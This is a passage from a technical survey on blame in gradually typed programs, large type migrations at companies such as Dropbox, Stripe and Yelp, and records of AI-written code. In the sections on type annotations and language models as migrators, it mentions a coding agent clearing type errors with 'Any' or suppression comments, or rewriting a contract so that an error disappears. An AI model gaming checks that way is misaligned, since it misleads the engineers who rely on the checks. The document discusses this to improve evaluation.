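4. The programmer adds types to `server`. The type checker rejects them, because −x is not at most 0 for every x.

This sequence is a blame trail. It ends at the faulty function but doesn't include a repair, which Lazarek and colleagues treat as a separate question.

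A verifier could be used in place of the type checker, although none of the studies in this section tried this. If a contract in the shop blamed `discount`, a programmer could try to prove that the rule never returns a negative number, and the proof would fail for prices below 10. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a type error, though, because verifiers also fail to prove many true statements.

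### Labels and stack traces

An error message usually includes a simpler clue, the stack trace, which lists the calls in progress when the program stopped. A programmer who looks at the first untyped module on that list might find the bug just as well without blame. The experiment therefore runs several versions of the rational programmer, some that follow the blame label and use the stack trace only when an error has no label, and others that always use the trace. Under Erasure, which checks no types at run time, the trace is the only clue.

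Transient makes shallow checks and blames a list of modules, so one version follows the module added to the list first and another follows the one added last. A final version picks modules at random. It always succeeds because it eventually reaches the faulty module, but the number of modules it goes through varies widely. The other versions usually succeed after adding types to a single module, so their success isn't due to luck.

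In real debugging, someone also has to work out the types. The experiment avoids this step by using programs whose modules already exist in both typed and untyped versions, so the algorithm only has to swap one for the other.

### Bugs in the code

The 2021 experiment used ten programs, from a 182-line Snake game to a 7,396-line tool that produces PDF files. Lazarek and colleagues planted bugs using 16 kinds of small edits, such as swapping two arguments, replacing a plus with a minus or making a public method private. They kept a bug only if the type checker would reject it, the fully untyped program crashed because of it, and the crash's stack trace included at least three modules. They sampled 752 of the resulting faulty programs and 96 mixes of typed and untyped modules for each, which gave 72,192 scenarios that took more than 30,000 hours of computing to run.

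The versions that followed blame, under Natural (full checks with wrappers) or Transient, found the bug in 85 to 90% of scenarios. Those that used only stack traces, including Erasure, found it in less than 80%. Compared with Erasure, the success rate was almost 12 percentage points higher for Natural with blame and almost 9 points higher for Transient with blame. Under Natural, following blame succeeded where using only stack traces failed in about 11% of scenarios, and the reverse never happened.

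One of the programs is a card game in which the faulty `player` module gives a method a different name from the one the `dealer` module expects. Natural blamed `player` immediately. Its stack trace listed only `main`, which already had types, so the version that ignored the blame label had no untyped module to try next.

When the label and the trace both led to the bug, they usually took about the same number of steps. The benefit of blame came from the minority of scenarios where the trace did not lead to the bug. Lazarek and colleagues conclude that blame is not critical in most cases and question whether it is worth the slowdown.

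Natural did better than Transient in only about 4% of scenarios, a small share given that Transient can blame innocent modules and leave out guilty ones. But in 967 scenarios, Transient's list of blamed modules was empty, which should be impossible, since it means that typed code is blaming itself. The cause was how Transient handles functions that receive other functions. When a program calls `filter(f, xs)`, for example, Transient needs to record that the inputs of `f` come from the list `xs`, but its blame map didn't. Under Transient, about 770 more scenarios exceeded the limit of four minutes or 6 GB of memory. The same programs normally finish in a few seconds, and no mix exceeded the limits under Natural.

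The experiment is also biased towards Erasure because it includes only bugs that crash the untyped program, which excludes every bug that Erasure would miss. For three of the programs, Lazarek and colleagues tried including any bug that Natural could detect. The preliminary results suggested that Natural's blame may be much more useful than everything else on such bugs.

This matters for specifications with conditions such as "at least 0", because violating one, as the −5 in case A does, usually doesn't cause a crash. The 12-point advantage therefore probably understates how much checks with blame would help with this kind of bug, but this inference is based on a small follow-up.

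### Contracts with conditions

Lazarek, King and others had already tested a similar search on contracts in 2020. Their algorithm makes the blamed component's contract more precise and runs the program again, which is known as blame shifting. The search succeeds if the blame can't shift any further and the last component blamed is the faulty one.

Lazarek's 2024 dissertation, which repeats the experiment with a revised design, explains the search using a program that should generate prime numbers but produces a 4. Three functions are involved:

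- `primes` is the final stream of numbers. Its contract requires primes, so it gets the blame for the 4.
- `sieve` builds that stream. Giving it a contract that requires a stream, or a stream of integers, changes nothing, because its output satisfies both. The blame moves to `sieve` only when its contract also requires that no number be divisible by an earlier one.
- `sift` removes the multiples of a number. It gets the blame once its contract requires that no multiples remain, and the bug is there. The function removes numbers that leave a remainder of 1 instead of 0.

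The contracts that moved the blame are close to full specifications of `sieve` and `sift`, and verifying the two functions would require much the same conditions. A verified component comes with such a specification, but for model-written code, somebody would have to write one for each component along the trail.

The 2020 experiment found that blame shifting works, but it had no comparison with stack traces, so it couldn't show that the labels were responsible, as the 2021 paper points out. The dissertation adds that comparison and finds that blame helped as expected, but stack traces did nearly as well.

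Both versions of the search ran the program with the same contracts and differed only in whether they read the label, so the result doesn't show that contracts were nearly useless. It suggests that much of a contract's value comes from stopping the program close to the mistake, where even a plain stack trace is informative.

### Mistakes in the types

Both experiments assume that the types or contracts are right. Lazarek and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2023. They started from TypeScript, whose programmers often use libraries written in plain JavaScript. Volunteers write type interfaces that state what each library function takes and returns, and share them in a public collection called DefinitelyTyped. The volunteers are often not the library's authors, and they make mistakes.

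In the paper's example, a library function returns each user's data as a list of pairs, but the interface declares a hash table, a structure for looking up values by key. The client, the code that uses the library, relies on the interface. It consists of a `main` module that calls the library and a typed `summarize` module that reads the users' ages.

| Strategy | Where the program stops | Where the search goes |
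|---|---|---|
| Natural | When the data passes through the interface | To the library, where adding types exposes the mismatch |
| Transient | When `summarize` reads a user's data | To `main`, then to the library |
| Erasure | When `summarize` looks up an age | To `main`, where it gets stuck |

The experiment used the same ten programs, but Lazarek and colleagues rearranged each into a client, an interface and a library. They planted mistakes in the interface, for instance by swapping the types of two arguments or replacing a type with one that allows anything. Since the clients were written for the correct interface, a small adaptor module made each client behave as though its programmer had believed the wrong one. Of nearly a thousand planted mistakes, 294 had an effect that Natural's checks could detect, and each of these had 100 scenarios, for a total of 29,400. A search succeeded if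 the type checker exposed the mismatch or the error blamed the interface.

| What the search follows | Bugs in code (2021) | Mistakes in interfaces (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, blame labels | 85–90% | nearly 90% |
| Transient, blame labels | 85–90% | nearly 70% |
| Erasure, stack traces | under 80% | just under 65% |
| Transient, stack traces | under 80% | slightly below Erasure |
| Natural, stack traces | under 80% | about 45% |

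Natural did best with its labels and worst without them. It checks a value as soon as the value crosses the interface. The library function has already returned and left the stack, so the trace usually lists only client modules. Adding types to those modules cannot expose the mistake, because the conflict is between the interface and the library. In about 11,500 scenarios, Natural detected the mismatch but the stack trace did not help. Erasure checks nothing at the interface, so the program keeps running and may crash later inside the library, when the library uses a bad value the client passed to it. The trace then includes a library module.

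The same thing would happen in the shop. When the check on the discount rule's result fails in case A, the rule has already finished. The stack trace would list `charge` and the code that called it but not `discount`, so a programmer without the label would first examine the verified component.

Early checks without blame can thus be worse for debugging than no checks. This matters for SCIO\* and SecRef\*, whose failed checks carry no label. But a later crash isn't guaranteed. Under Erasure, about 1,200 scenarios ended with no error, probably with wrong results, and under Transient, more than 1,000 did.

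Programmers often can't add types to somebody else's library, so Lazarek and colleagues counted the results again, treating every search that needed to change the library as a failure. Natural with blame was still the most successful by a wide margin, and the versions that used only stack traces never succeeded. The researchers caution that this count reuses old data, and that a real programmer who couldn't change the library would skip its modules in a trace and try the next client module.

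The selection of mistakes slightly favoured Natural, because Natural had to be able to detect every one. On the other hand, Racket's ordinary error messages are unusually informative. JavaScript often carries on after a mistake and produces sparse stack traces, so Erasure might do worse in TypeScript than it did here. The paper recommends running programs under Erasure in production and switching to Natural with blame to debug problems.

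### How people debug

People may not behave like the algorithm, because they follow hunches and take shortcuts. Lazarek and colleagues write that they do this themselves and often reach a dead end. The experiments also leave out the work of writing types. In the 2021 paper, Lazarek and colleagues conjecture that different programmers would usually write equivalent types. The experiments measure effort by the number of modules that receive types, so a bug that takes ten seconds to find counts the same as one that takes ten hours if both require types in the same number of modules.

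The method is best read as a test of whether error messages contain the information needed to find the bug. If a programmer who follows every label still can't find it, the problem is in the labels. If the algorithm succeeds, a person could find the bug by following the same steps, but might not follow them. A coding agent can repeat a fixed procedure for as long as necessary, so the simulation may describe agents better than people, provided the agent can't rewrite the contract to make the error go away.

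Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied human developers, but tested program slices instead of blame labels. A slice leaves out the parts of a program that had no bearing on a particular result, here an error message, whereas a blame label singles out a suspect. The researchers recruited 30 developers online who had worked in the software industry and knew TypeScript, and gave each six small faulty programs. For three of the six, chosen at random, the editor blurred the code that the slice had ruled out. The developers marked the code they would change and described a fix, with up to 15 minutes per program.

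The tool was a simulation. The researchers had prepared the slices and error messages in advance, and the developers could not edit the code.

Slices changed what developers wanted to fix. One program has a function called `thrice`, which takes another function as its argument, as `charge` takes a pricing rule. The program passes `thrice` a function that works on numbers when it needs one that works on text. Without the slice, 80% suggested changing `thrice`, which was correct. With it, 57% suggested changing the function that was passed in.

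Another program shows the limits of both slices and blame. The researchers adapted it from a counterexample in the 2020 contract study. Two functions take items from the same list, and the first should take two strings but takes three. The second function then gets a number and the program fails. Blame falls on the second function, even when its types are stated more precisely, because the first function never passed a bad value and only used up the strings. Among developers who had the slice, only 6% marked the line that crashed, compared with 36% of those without it. But 78% of those with the slice wanted to change the contents of the list, while the paper puts the mistake in the loop that takes one string too many. Components that share data can cause failures like this even if every value that crosses a boundary passes its check.

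In 30% of the tasks with slices, the developers never switched to the full program. They gave the tool an average usability score of 75.7 out of 100, a little above the typical 70 or so for such surveys. Bañados Schwerter and colleagues acknowledge that the programs were short and chosen to suit slicing, that 30 people are too few for statistical conclusions, and that they did not compare slices with blame. The study is evidence that better error information changes people's diagnoses, but not of how often blame would lead a person to the bug.

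### Looking for failures before the program runs

All of these searches begin with a program that has failed, whereas static blame looks for certain failures without running the program. Untyped code can hide a conflict from the type checker, for example when text passes through an untyped variable into a function that needs a number. A static tool follows the paths that values could take through the program and reports such conflicts, so it can find mistakes on paths that no test has taken.

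In the shop, such a tool could find a caller that passes text as a price. A tool that compares only types would miss the bad discount rule, because x − 10 is an integer, as its type requires. Finding the bad rule would take reasoning about conditions, like the symbolic execution that Moy and colleagues used to remove unnecessary checks.

### Model-written code and someone else's specification

Suppose a person writes the specification for a pricing rule, a model writes the rule, and the verified `charge` relies on the specification. The 2023 experiment is the most relevant to this arrangement. Its interfaces, like the specification, are written by someone other than the author of the code behind them, and its clients rely on the interface without checking the library. It is also the only one of these experiments in which the agreement is wrong, as in case D. In that experiment, Natural's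 labels had an advantage of about 25 percentage points over Erasure, roughly double their advantage for bugs in code.

The two situations differ too much for the numbers to carry over. The planted mistakes were in types, while case D involves a condition. The library was always correct, whereas a model might write a faulty rule behind a faulty specification. The search also counted as a success once it exposed the mismatch, which doesn't show which side to change, so in the shop it would end at the same boundary in cases A and D.

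None of these studies directly tests model-written components or machine-checked proofs. Researchers could adapt the 2023 design to do so by having a model write the code around verified components and planting mistakes in the conditions, such as "greater than 0" for "at least 0". They could then give developers or coding agents labels, stack traces or neither, and measure how often each group finds the mistake and how often it changes correct code instead.

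## What large type migrations show about moving boundaries

The experiments on blame used short programs whose typed versions already existed, but several companies have had to write types for programs of millions of lines that engineers were changing every day. These migrations are the best-documented case of a checked region growing inside an unchecked one. A team that verified a large program one component at a time would meet many of the same problems. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own engineers, who chose what to measure and rarely had anything to compare their results with.

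### Six migrations

*Our journey to type checking 4 million lines of Python* (Lehtosalo, 2019) describes how Dropbox added types to its Python code with mypy, a type checker that Lehtosalo started as a PhD project. Stripe's *Sorbet* describes the type checker that the company wrote for its own Ruby code and later released. Shopify, which also has a very large Ruby program, adopted Sorbet in 2019. Eightfold's *From zero to type-safe* covers another large Python program.

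Stripe's *Migrating millions of lines of code to TypeScript* and Yelp's *Migrating a large Flow monorepo to TypeScript* (2026) describe switching to TypeScript from Flow, another type checker for JavaScript. That code already had types, but the boundary problem is similar because neither checker can read the other's files.

| Program | Size | How the boundary moved | Result, by the company's own count |
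|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, Python | Almost 4 million lines | Module by module, mostly by hand | About three years |
| Stripe, Ruby | Over 15 million lines | File by file | 85% of non-test files at the "strict" level after almost four years |
| Shopify, Ruby | 37,000 files | File by file | 80% of files at the "true" level or higher after about a year |
| Eightfold, Python | Over 4 million lines | Module by module, most-imported first | No overall figure |
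| Stripe, Flow to TypeScript | Over 3.7 million lines | All at once | 37,000 suppressed errors |
| Yelp, Flow to TypeScript | 1.4 million lines | Package by package, deepest dependencies first | Three years and seven months, 6,000 suppressed errors |

Yelp's engineers had a tool that turned TypeScript declarations into Flow ones, but nothing that worked in the other direction. A team could therefore convert a package only after all the packages it depended on had been converted. Most packages took a day or two, but the migration took years because the teams that owned them had other work. Eventually the engineers in charge scored each package by how much progress its conversion would unblock, and asked the owners of high-scoring packages to go first.

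The parts of Stripe's dashboard were too entangled for engineers to find a usable order in which to convert them. The engineers adapted a conversion script from another company, Airtable, spent about a year preparing, and converted everything on one Sunday in March. Airbnb also relied on scripts, which converted projects of more than 50,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript in a day, according to *ts-migrate*.

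Eightfold first added types to the modules that most others import, since types there help every caller at once. Dropbox didn't, and Lehtosalo regrets it. At first mypy read only a few Python files, and any value from a file it didn't read had the type `Any`, which mypy doesn't check. Two groups of modules could therefore be typed separately, with unread code between them. In the worst cases, when Dropbox's engineers connected two such groups, the types were incompatible and needed many changes.

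This could easily happen with proofs. One team might verify `charge` with prices in whole cents while another verifies an invoice module with prices in dollars. Both proofs would be correct. If unverified code carries values between the modules, nobody sees the conflict until someone verifies that code. Contracts at both boundaries wouldn't necessarily catch it, because a price of 500 cents would also pass as 500 dollars. Agreeing on the specifications of shared values first, as Lehtosalo wished Dropbox had done with its basic libraries, takes less work than changing two finished proofs.

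### Escape types

A type checker for a half-migrated program needs some type for values it knows nothing about. TypeScript calls it `any`, Python `Any` and Sorbet `T.untyped`. In the blame calculus, the dynamic type `Dyn` has the same purpose, but a value can leave it only through a cast, which carries a label. In TypeScript, a value of type `any` can go wherever the program expects another type, and no cast marks the spot:

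```
const fee: any = form.fee;            // the text "2", from a web form
const total: number = price + fee;    // 5 + "2" gives the text "52"
charge(total, rule);
```

TypeScript accepts all three lines. JavaScript joins a number and a string when it adds them, so a customer who should pay 7 gets a price of "52". A contract that tests `price >= 0` also accepts this value, because JavaScript converts "52" to a number before comparing. If the contract also tested that the price is a number, the check would fail on the last line and blame the module that called `charge`, although the mistake came from the module that read the form, two lines earlier. A cast from `Dyn` on the second line would have stopped the program there, with a label pointing to the value from the form.

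Code can contain `any` even where no programmer wrote it. Besides the unread files at Dropbox, untyped third-party libraries were a common source. Eightfold's engineers decided against banning calls from typed code to untyped functions, even in their strictest modules, because the ban would penalize the team that typed its code first. Their strict modules are therefore fully annotated but may still receive unchecked values.

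Eightfold uses a script to reject any proposed change in which a new function in a partly typed module lacks a type for an argument or its result, so the untyped part of the program can only shrink. But the script only checks that annotations are present, and `Any` counts as one. An engineer in a hurry, or a coding agent told to make the tests pass, could satisfy it by writing `Any` everywhere. Verification has the same problem when a program without a postcondition passes the verifier. A rule that every new function must have a specification would also need to set a minimum for what the specification guarantees.

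### Levels, lists and suppressions

Sorbet lets programmers set a strictness level for each file in a comment at the top. As Shopify explains, Sorbet doesn't read files marked `ignore`. At `false`, it checks little beyond syntax and whether names exist. At `true`, it also checks calls, but it treats arguments without annotations as `T.untyped`. Only `strict` requires every method to have a signature stating its argument and result types.

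Shopify's engineers learned to avoid Sorbet's `ignore` because it put error messages in the wrong place. If one file defines a name and another uses it, ignoring the first makes Sorbet report an error in the second, even though the second isn't at fault. Sorbet can't report the file that caused the error because it never opened that file. This happens at compile time, but missed crossings shift blame in a similar way at run time.

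The levels had benefits too. Shopify's engineers compared production errors before and after they introduced Sorbet in a command-line tool that all their developers use. With every file at `false`, crashes caused by misspelled names stopped, except in code that constructs names while it runs. Moving about 20% of the files to `true` reduced crashes from calls to missing methods in those files. The comparison covered only one program, and Shopify calls the results preliminary.

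A second way to handle old code is to keep a list of tolerated errors. Guo and Wu, in *Modernizing your TypeScript codebase with bulk suppressions*, describe a tool at TikTok that records every existing error in a separate generated file and reports only new ones. Each entry refers to a function or similar region by name, so it stays valid when lines move. In 51 projects, 4,017 of 18,998 files needed at least one entry. The most common error, with 10,051 entries, was using a property that doesn't exist on the declared type.

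Guo and Wu regard these as problems in the types, since the code worked before, and many probably are. But the bad discount rule in case A also works until somebody buys an item priced below 10, so past success is weak evidence that an error is harmless. The list also makes later debugging harder, because a function on it looks fully typed in the source file. A blame system could compensate by treating each function on the list as unverified.

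The third device is a comment that silences the checker for the next line. Stripe's conversion script first produced 97,000 of these. Improving the script cut that to 37,000, compared with about 5,000 under Flow. Stripe describes this as one per thousand lines, but its totals for comments and lines come to one per hundred. Yelp's engineers tried to avoid such comments but ended with about 6,000, a third of which they added automatically to the last few dozen packages to finish on time.

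Both companies nevertheless reported higher type coverage (the share of code with a known type) than with Flow. At Yelp it rose from 83.15% to 96.44%. A line can count towards coverage even if a comment suppresses a type error on it, so the percentage doesn't show how reliable the types are.

Suppressions are worse for blame than `any`. `any` gives the checker no information about a value, whereas a suppression hides a conflict that the checker has found and leaves the declared type in place for other code to rely on. The blame theorem guarantees that the side with the more precise type is not at fault, on the assumption that values there have that type. If a suppressed line produces text where the declared type is a number, that assumption fails inside the typed region, and a later check can blame an untyped module that only received the text.

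### Declarations for other people's libraries

Programs also depend on libraries that the team cannot migrate. TypeScript programmers get type declarations for these libraries from DefinitelyTyped, a collection maintained by volunteers. Lazarek and colleagues cite five studies of errors in these declarations, and their experiment on mistaken interfaces imitates this situation.

Feldthaus and Møller published the earliest of the five in 2014. They compared the declarations of ten JavaScript libraries with the libraries' code and found 142 errors. In 2017, Williams and colleagues reported on 122 libraries. They turned each library's declaration into run-time checks based on the blame calculus, then ran the library's tests. The library or its tests violated the declaration in 62 of the 122 cases.

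That second figure covers only libraries with usable tests, and tests exercise only some of a library's functions, so it doesn't give the error rate for DefinitelyTyped as a whole. It also doesn't show whether the declaration or the library was wrong in each case. Still, about half of these shared interfaces conflicted with the code around them, although programmers relied on them every day. Lazarek and colleagues add that Typed Racket's types for its own run-time library had similar mistakes.

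The specifications that Dafny accepts without proof for external code have the same weakness. If declarations of simple types are wrong this often, specifications with conditions are unlikely to be more accurate without testing. Williams and colleagues' method would apply directly to them, because a condition such as "at least 0" can be checked while the library's own tests run.

### Why most industrial systems erase types

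Nearly all the systems in these accounts discard types before the program runs, so they can't assign blame. Microsoft, for example, advertises that "TypeScript becomes JavaScript via the delete key". The most familiar reason for discarding types is speed, which is understandable given the slowdowns that researchers measured for full checks.

Erasure also makes a migration much safer, because an erased type can be wrong without changing what the program does. Stripe's engineers put 3.7 million converted lines into production with 37,000 known type errors, and the deployment went without unpleasant surprises. With full run-time checks, any of those errors could have stopped a working page.

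Run-time checks can also change a program that has no type errors. In 22 of the 122 libraries that Williams and colleagues tested, the checks altered the behaviour of the library or its tests. The checks used JavaScript's standard mechanism for wrapping objects, and some code behaves differently because a wrapped object isn't identical to the original.

Most of what engineers wanted from types comes before the program runs. Lehtosalo lists benefits such as documentation that can't go out of date, easier restructuring and faster feedback than tests provide. In a Yelp survey, 82% of engineers felt more productive with TypeScript than with Flow. Lazarek and colleagues found that early checks without blame were less useful for debugging than ordinary crashes, so a company that didn't want the overhead of tracking blame had little reason to add checks.

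Without run-time checks, a company loses the chance to learn from the program itself that a type is wrong. Dropbox made one exception when its engineers wrote mypyc, a compiler that turns type annotations into run-time checks and uses them to produce faster code. They applied it to mypy, which was already fully annotated, and a complete run became about four times faster. That fits the measurements from Typed Racket, where fully typed programs sometimes ran faster than untyped ones.

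Sorbet is the main exception among the type checkers here because, by default, a method with a signature checks its arguments and result on every call. According to comments in the code, published on gem.sh, this is so that methods don't need their own checks against bad calls from untyped code. Meyer makes the same argument against defensive programming, with preconditions instead of signatures.

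When a check fails, Sorbet reports which argument or result was wrong, the line of the call, and the line where the method is defined, as the code on gem.sh shows. The message doesn't assign blame, but a programmer can do so using Meyer's rule. If a bad argument first passed through a method without a signature, the reported call is in that method, which may only have forwarded the value.

According to Sorbet's documentation, programmers can turn off its checks for a single method, or have failures logged instead of stopping the program. A team could therefore keep the checks at the boundaries where blame matters and drop them in an inner loop.

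### Choosing the next module

A team that does use full checks has to add types in an order that keeps the program usable. Greenman, Felleisen and Dimoulas (2023) tested in *How Profilers Can Help Navigate Type Migration* whether a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, can be used to choose the next module to type. Racket has an unusual boundary profiler that measures how much time the checks at each boundary take.

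In one example, adding types to the `main` module of a four-module program made it 2.9 times slower. The boundary profiler attributed 18% of the running time to checks, most of it between `main` and the untyped module `pop`. Adding types to `pop` cut the slowdown to 1.2 times. Adding types to a different module on a hunch, with shallow checks, would have made the program nine times slower.

To find out how often this works, the researchers again simulated programmers with algorithms. Each module could be untyped, have full checks (Natural) or have shallow checks (Transient), so a program with n modules has 3^n versions. They measured every version of 16 programs and ran 17 strategies from each of the 114,428 versions that were slower than the untyped program. Each strategy changed one boundary at a time until the program was as fast as the untyped one or the strategy had no further change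 to make. The best strategy found the boundary that slowed the program most and gave both of its modules full checks. It succeeded in almost 40% of cases when no step was allowed to slow the program, and in over 50% when two steps were.

Hejduk, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Mixed-Typed Migration with Profilers*, found a mistake in that analysis. It pooled all the cases, so programs with many versions dominated the result, and one of them, `synth`, supplied more than half of the cases. The random strategy used for comparison was also at a disadvantage because it chose shallow checks half the time, and these hardly ever succeed. When each program counted equally, the winning strategy of 2023 succeeded slightly over 30% of the time, while picking a boundary at random and giving both sides full checks succeeded nearly 40% of the time.

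The most successful strategy was a new one that follows the boundary profiler and takes a random step only when the profiler offers nothing useful, for instance because the slow boundary is with a library that the programmer can't change. It succeeded in over 40% of cases without a setback and over 50% with two setbacks. No strategy could succeed on four of the 16 programs, because no sequence of added types could restore their original speed.

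The corrected result still supports changing both sides of a boundary when its checks are slow. A verified component that spends its time checking an unverified neighbour would probably gain most if that neighbour were verified too. The profiler helps less than it first appeared to, and the experiment, like the ones on blame, leaves out the work of writing types. A bad random step therefore wastes very little in the experiment, but with proofs it could waste days of work and a good deal of computing.

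### Language models as migrators

In early 2023, Yelp's engineers tried using language models to fix the errors left by their conversion scripts, but the models weren't good enough. Models available at the end of the migration did better but still couldn't reliably convert whole packages without help. Yelp found that the models handle TypeScript better than Flow, which the company attributes to the larger amount of TypeScript online.

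Benchmarks of related migrations show uneven success. None of the following is about adding types, so they indicate only how well agents manage large mechanical changes:

- In *XStack* (2026), agents had to migrate whole machine-learning repositories and succeeded in 30 of 140 attempts. The automatic grader had passed 58, and judges rejected 28 of them. A second attempt, which told agents which experiment the grader would run, raised the success rate from 21% to 31%.
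- *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and effort setting on changes to whole repositories. When the task was to rewrite a program in another language, only 12.0% of the attempts that reached the second of its three stages passed it.
- *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (2025) covered ten projects. Five came out with every necessary change made and over 80% of tests passing. In three of the others, the agent found most of the code that needed changing but broke the program while changing it.

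In *XStack*, judges rejected nearly half of the results that had passed automatic grading, which is the most relevant figure for types. A type checker is also an automatic grader, and code can pass it by using `any` or a suppression comment. An agent could therefore add types to a module and clear every error without giving neighbouring modules any more protection than before. Evaluations of such agents should count escape types and suppressions as well as remaining errors.

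*Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a more cautious way to change how Python packages are built. About 4,300 lines of ordinary code decide what to do and check the outcome, while a model makes the edits. The pipeline opened a pull request for 80.2% of the simplest tasks. Most of the rest were cases it declined because it couldn't migrate them safely. When an agent can't prove a component correct, refusing is better than weakening the specification, because a refusal keeps the component on the list of unverified code.

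Reviewers accept much of what agents submit. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests from five agents and found acceptance rates from 66.1% for new features to 82.1% for documentation. These figures don't separate out type annotations, and an accepted change isn't necessarily correct. A reviewer may well approve a type because it looks plausible, as presumably happened with the mistakes in DefinitelyTyped. Eightfold's engineers call types from language models "educated guesses" and prefer to derive types from real calls. Their tool records the types of arguments and results in 1 to 2% of production calls and drafts annotations for a person to correct.

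Types inferred from recorded calls can preserve existing bugs. If a function wrongly returns no value for some customers, its inferred type will allow a missing value, and the annotation will then treat the bug as correct behaviour. A specification drafted from recorded behaviour would have the same problem. If the pricing rule in case A had been running for a month, the recording would include −5, and the drafted condition would allow it.

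### From types to proofs

The companies could tolerate many wrong types because erased types have no effect on a running program. Using `any` turns off checking for the values that pass through it, so 37,000 suppressions in a typed program are a nuisance that a team can work through later. A proof, however, uses its specifications as premises, so a false specification for external code undermines everything proved from it. Even a few unexamined assumptions may be enough to make a verified program's proofs worthless.

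Proofs are also far longer than type annotations, although agents now write most of the text. At Yelp, each package needed a day or two of work but waited years for its owners' attention, which suggests that writing may not be the main delay. Specifications need that attention too, because only someone who knows what a component is for can approve one, and those people usually have other work.

Stripe's Ruby migration introduced run-time checks before static ones, an order that would also suit proofs. In November 2016, almost a year before they started to write the static checker, Sorbet, its engineers began adding signatures that the program checked on every call. By the time Sorbet arrived, the signatures had already been tested against real values. Sorbet's documentation calls the run-time errors "invaluable" for gaining confidence in the signatures, and strongly advises against silencing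 them. *With types, seeing is believing* recounts that when Sorbet first ran, new errors went to the team introducing types, which worked out whether each was a real bug or a fault in the tooling before other engineers saw any.

A team could treat a specification the same way, running it as a contract that only logs violations and starting the proof once no new ones have appeared for a while. This works only for conditions a program can test, and it finds only mistakes that real inputs reveal, such as the shop's. Soon after the first customer returned something, the log would contain negative results from the pricing rule, and a reader would recognise these as refunds before any model had spent time trying to prove that `charge` obeys a ban the shop didn't want.

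## From a blamed component to its author and its repair

When the check on the discount rule fails in case A, the label identifies the component `discount`. The shop still has to find out which model wrote the rule, who approved it, and whether to change the rule or the condition it broke. The error report contains none of this, so the shop has to get the answers from records that people and tools kept when they wrote the code.

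Most teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message. The command `git blame`, which has nothing to do with blame labels, shows which commit last changed each line. That is only one of the records the shop needs:

| What the shop wants to know | Where to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted the rule | Version history | A later commit that only reformats the line hides the original one |
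| Which model wrote it, and from what prompt | A record of AI-written lines | The tool kept no record, or somebody deleted the conversation |
| Who reviewed it | The pull request | The reviewer approved hundreds of lines at once |
| Who wrote the condition that the rule broke | Version history of the specification | The condition exists only in a prompt |
| What the proof of `charge` covers | The stored proof and specification, with the checker's version and build settings | Only a status file survives |

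The fourth row helps tell case A from case D, where the ban on negative results is the mistake. If the ban dates from March and the shop began accepting returns in June, the ban is probably out of date. A programmer who looked up only the blamed rule would miss this.

Version history is less helpful when the defect is something missing. The discount rule is wrong because it has no lower limit, and `git blame` can't show who left out a line.

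### Records of AI-written code

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has proposed an open format for the second row, *Agent Trace* (2026). Each record lists ranges of lines and can point to a commit. For each range, it gives the type of contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and can include the model's name and a link to the conversation. To trace a line, a tool uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, opens that commit's record and finds the range containing the line.

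The model's name and the link are optional, so a valid record may contain little more than a file name, some line numbers and the word "ai". The format has no field for a reviewer, a specification or a proof, although a company could add them as free-form metadata. Without such metadata, the record for `charge` would look the same before and after somebody proved the code correct. The format also doesn't specify where to store the records or how to update them when Git rewrites history.

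Git AI is an open-source extension for Git. After each edit, the coding agent reports which lines it has just written. When the programmer commits the code, Git AI attaches a note with the session, the model, the human author and a link to the full conversation. Cunniffe explains in *Shipping Message-level Attribution* that each line now also links to the user message and the model's reasoning behind it.

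Merging or reordering commits creates new commits, and the old notes don't follow automatically. Git AI copies the notes to the new commits, but its documentation lists gaps, such as files moved with `git mv`. Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* (2026) describes fixes for merges that had dropped or misattributed records at several teams. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a record lost in an ordinary merge leaves a "confident but incomplete history".

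Git AI also depends on agents to report their own work. It records edits made between agent runs as human, so code from a tool it doesn't support would presumably count as human too. According to Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production*, the project is now part of OpenAI, so a company that sells coding models runs the tool that records which model wrote which code.

The Linux kernel project, by contrast, now records less than it used to. Its documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*, originally asked contributors to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming models gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line altogether, arguing that not everyone complied and that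 nobody had a clear use for the data (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that he needs to know when a model was involved so that he can review the code accordingly.

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that the project had decided by October to drop the requirement. Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter that introduces it instead of the changelog, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Anyone who traces a kernel bug through the history will therefore find a person but may not learn which AI model, if any, was used.

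A missing model name matters little when repairing a single bug, but it makes patterns harder to find, such as one version of a model repeatedly forgetting lower limits. Research data has a similar gap. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined datasets of security flaws and found none that labeled code as human- or AI-written in a form that users could act on.

Missing authorship records are hard to fill in afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code. When the researchers told them that a model had written it, they checked more and repaired it better. Developers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble distinguishing AI-written code even from their own. Software can look for patterns typical of a model, but *Code Fingerprints* (2026) notes that identifying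 the particular model is much harder than telling AI code from human code.

### Who answers for the code

Records of authorship don't establish who is responsible, but several organisations have rules that do. The current Linux kernel documentation gives the human who submits a change full responsibility for it and forbids AI agents from signing off on code. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* names the person who selected, edited and reviewed the AI's output as the author. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) names the person directing the agent as the author. One reason is that the quality rules its project follows require someone other than the originator to verify the work, so the originator must be known.

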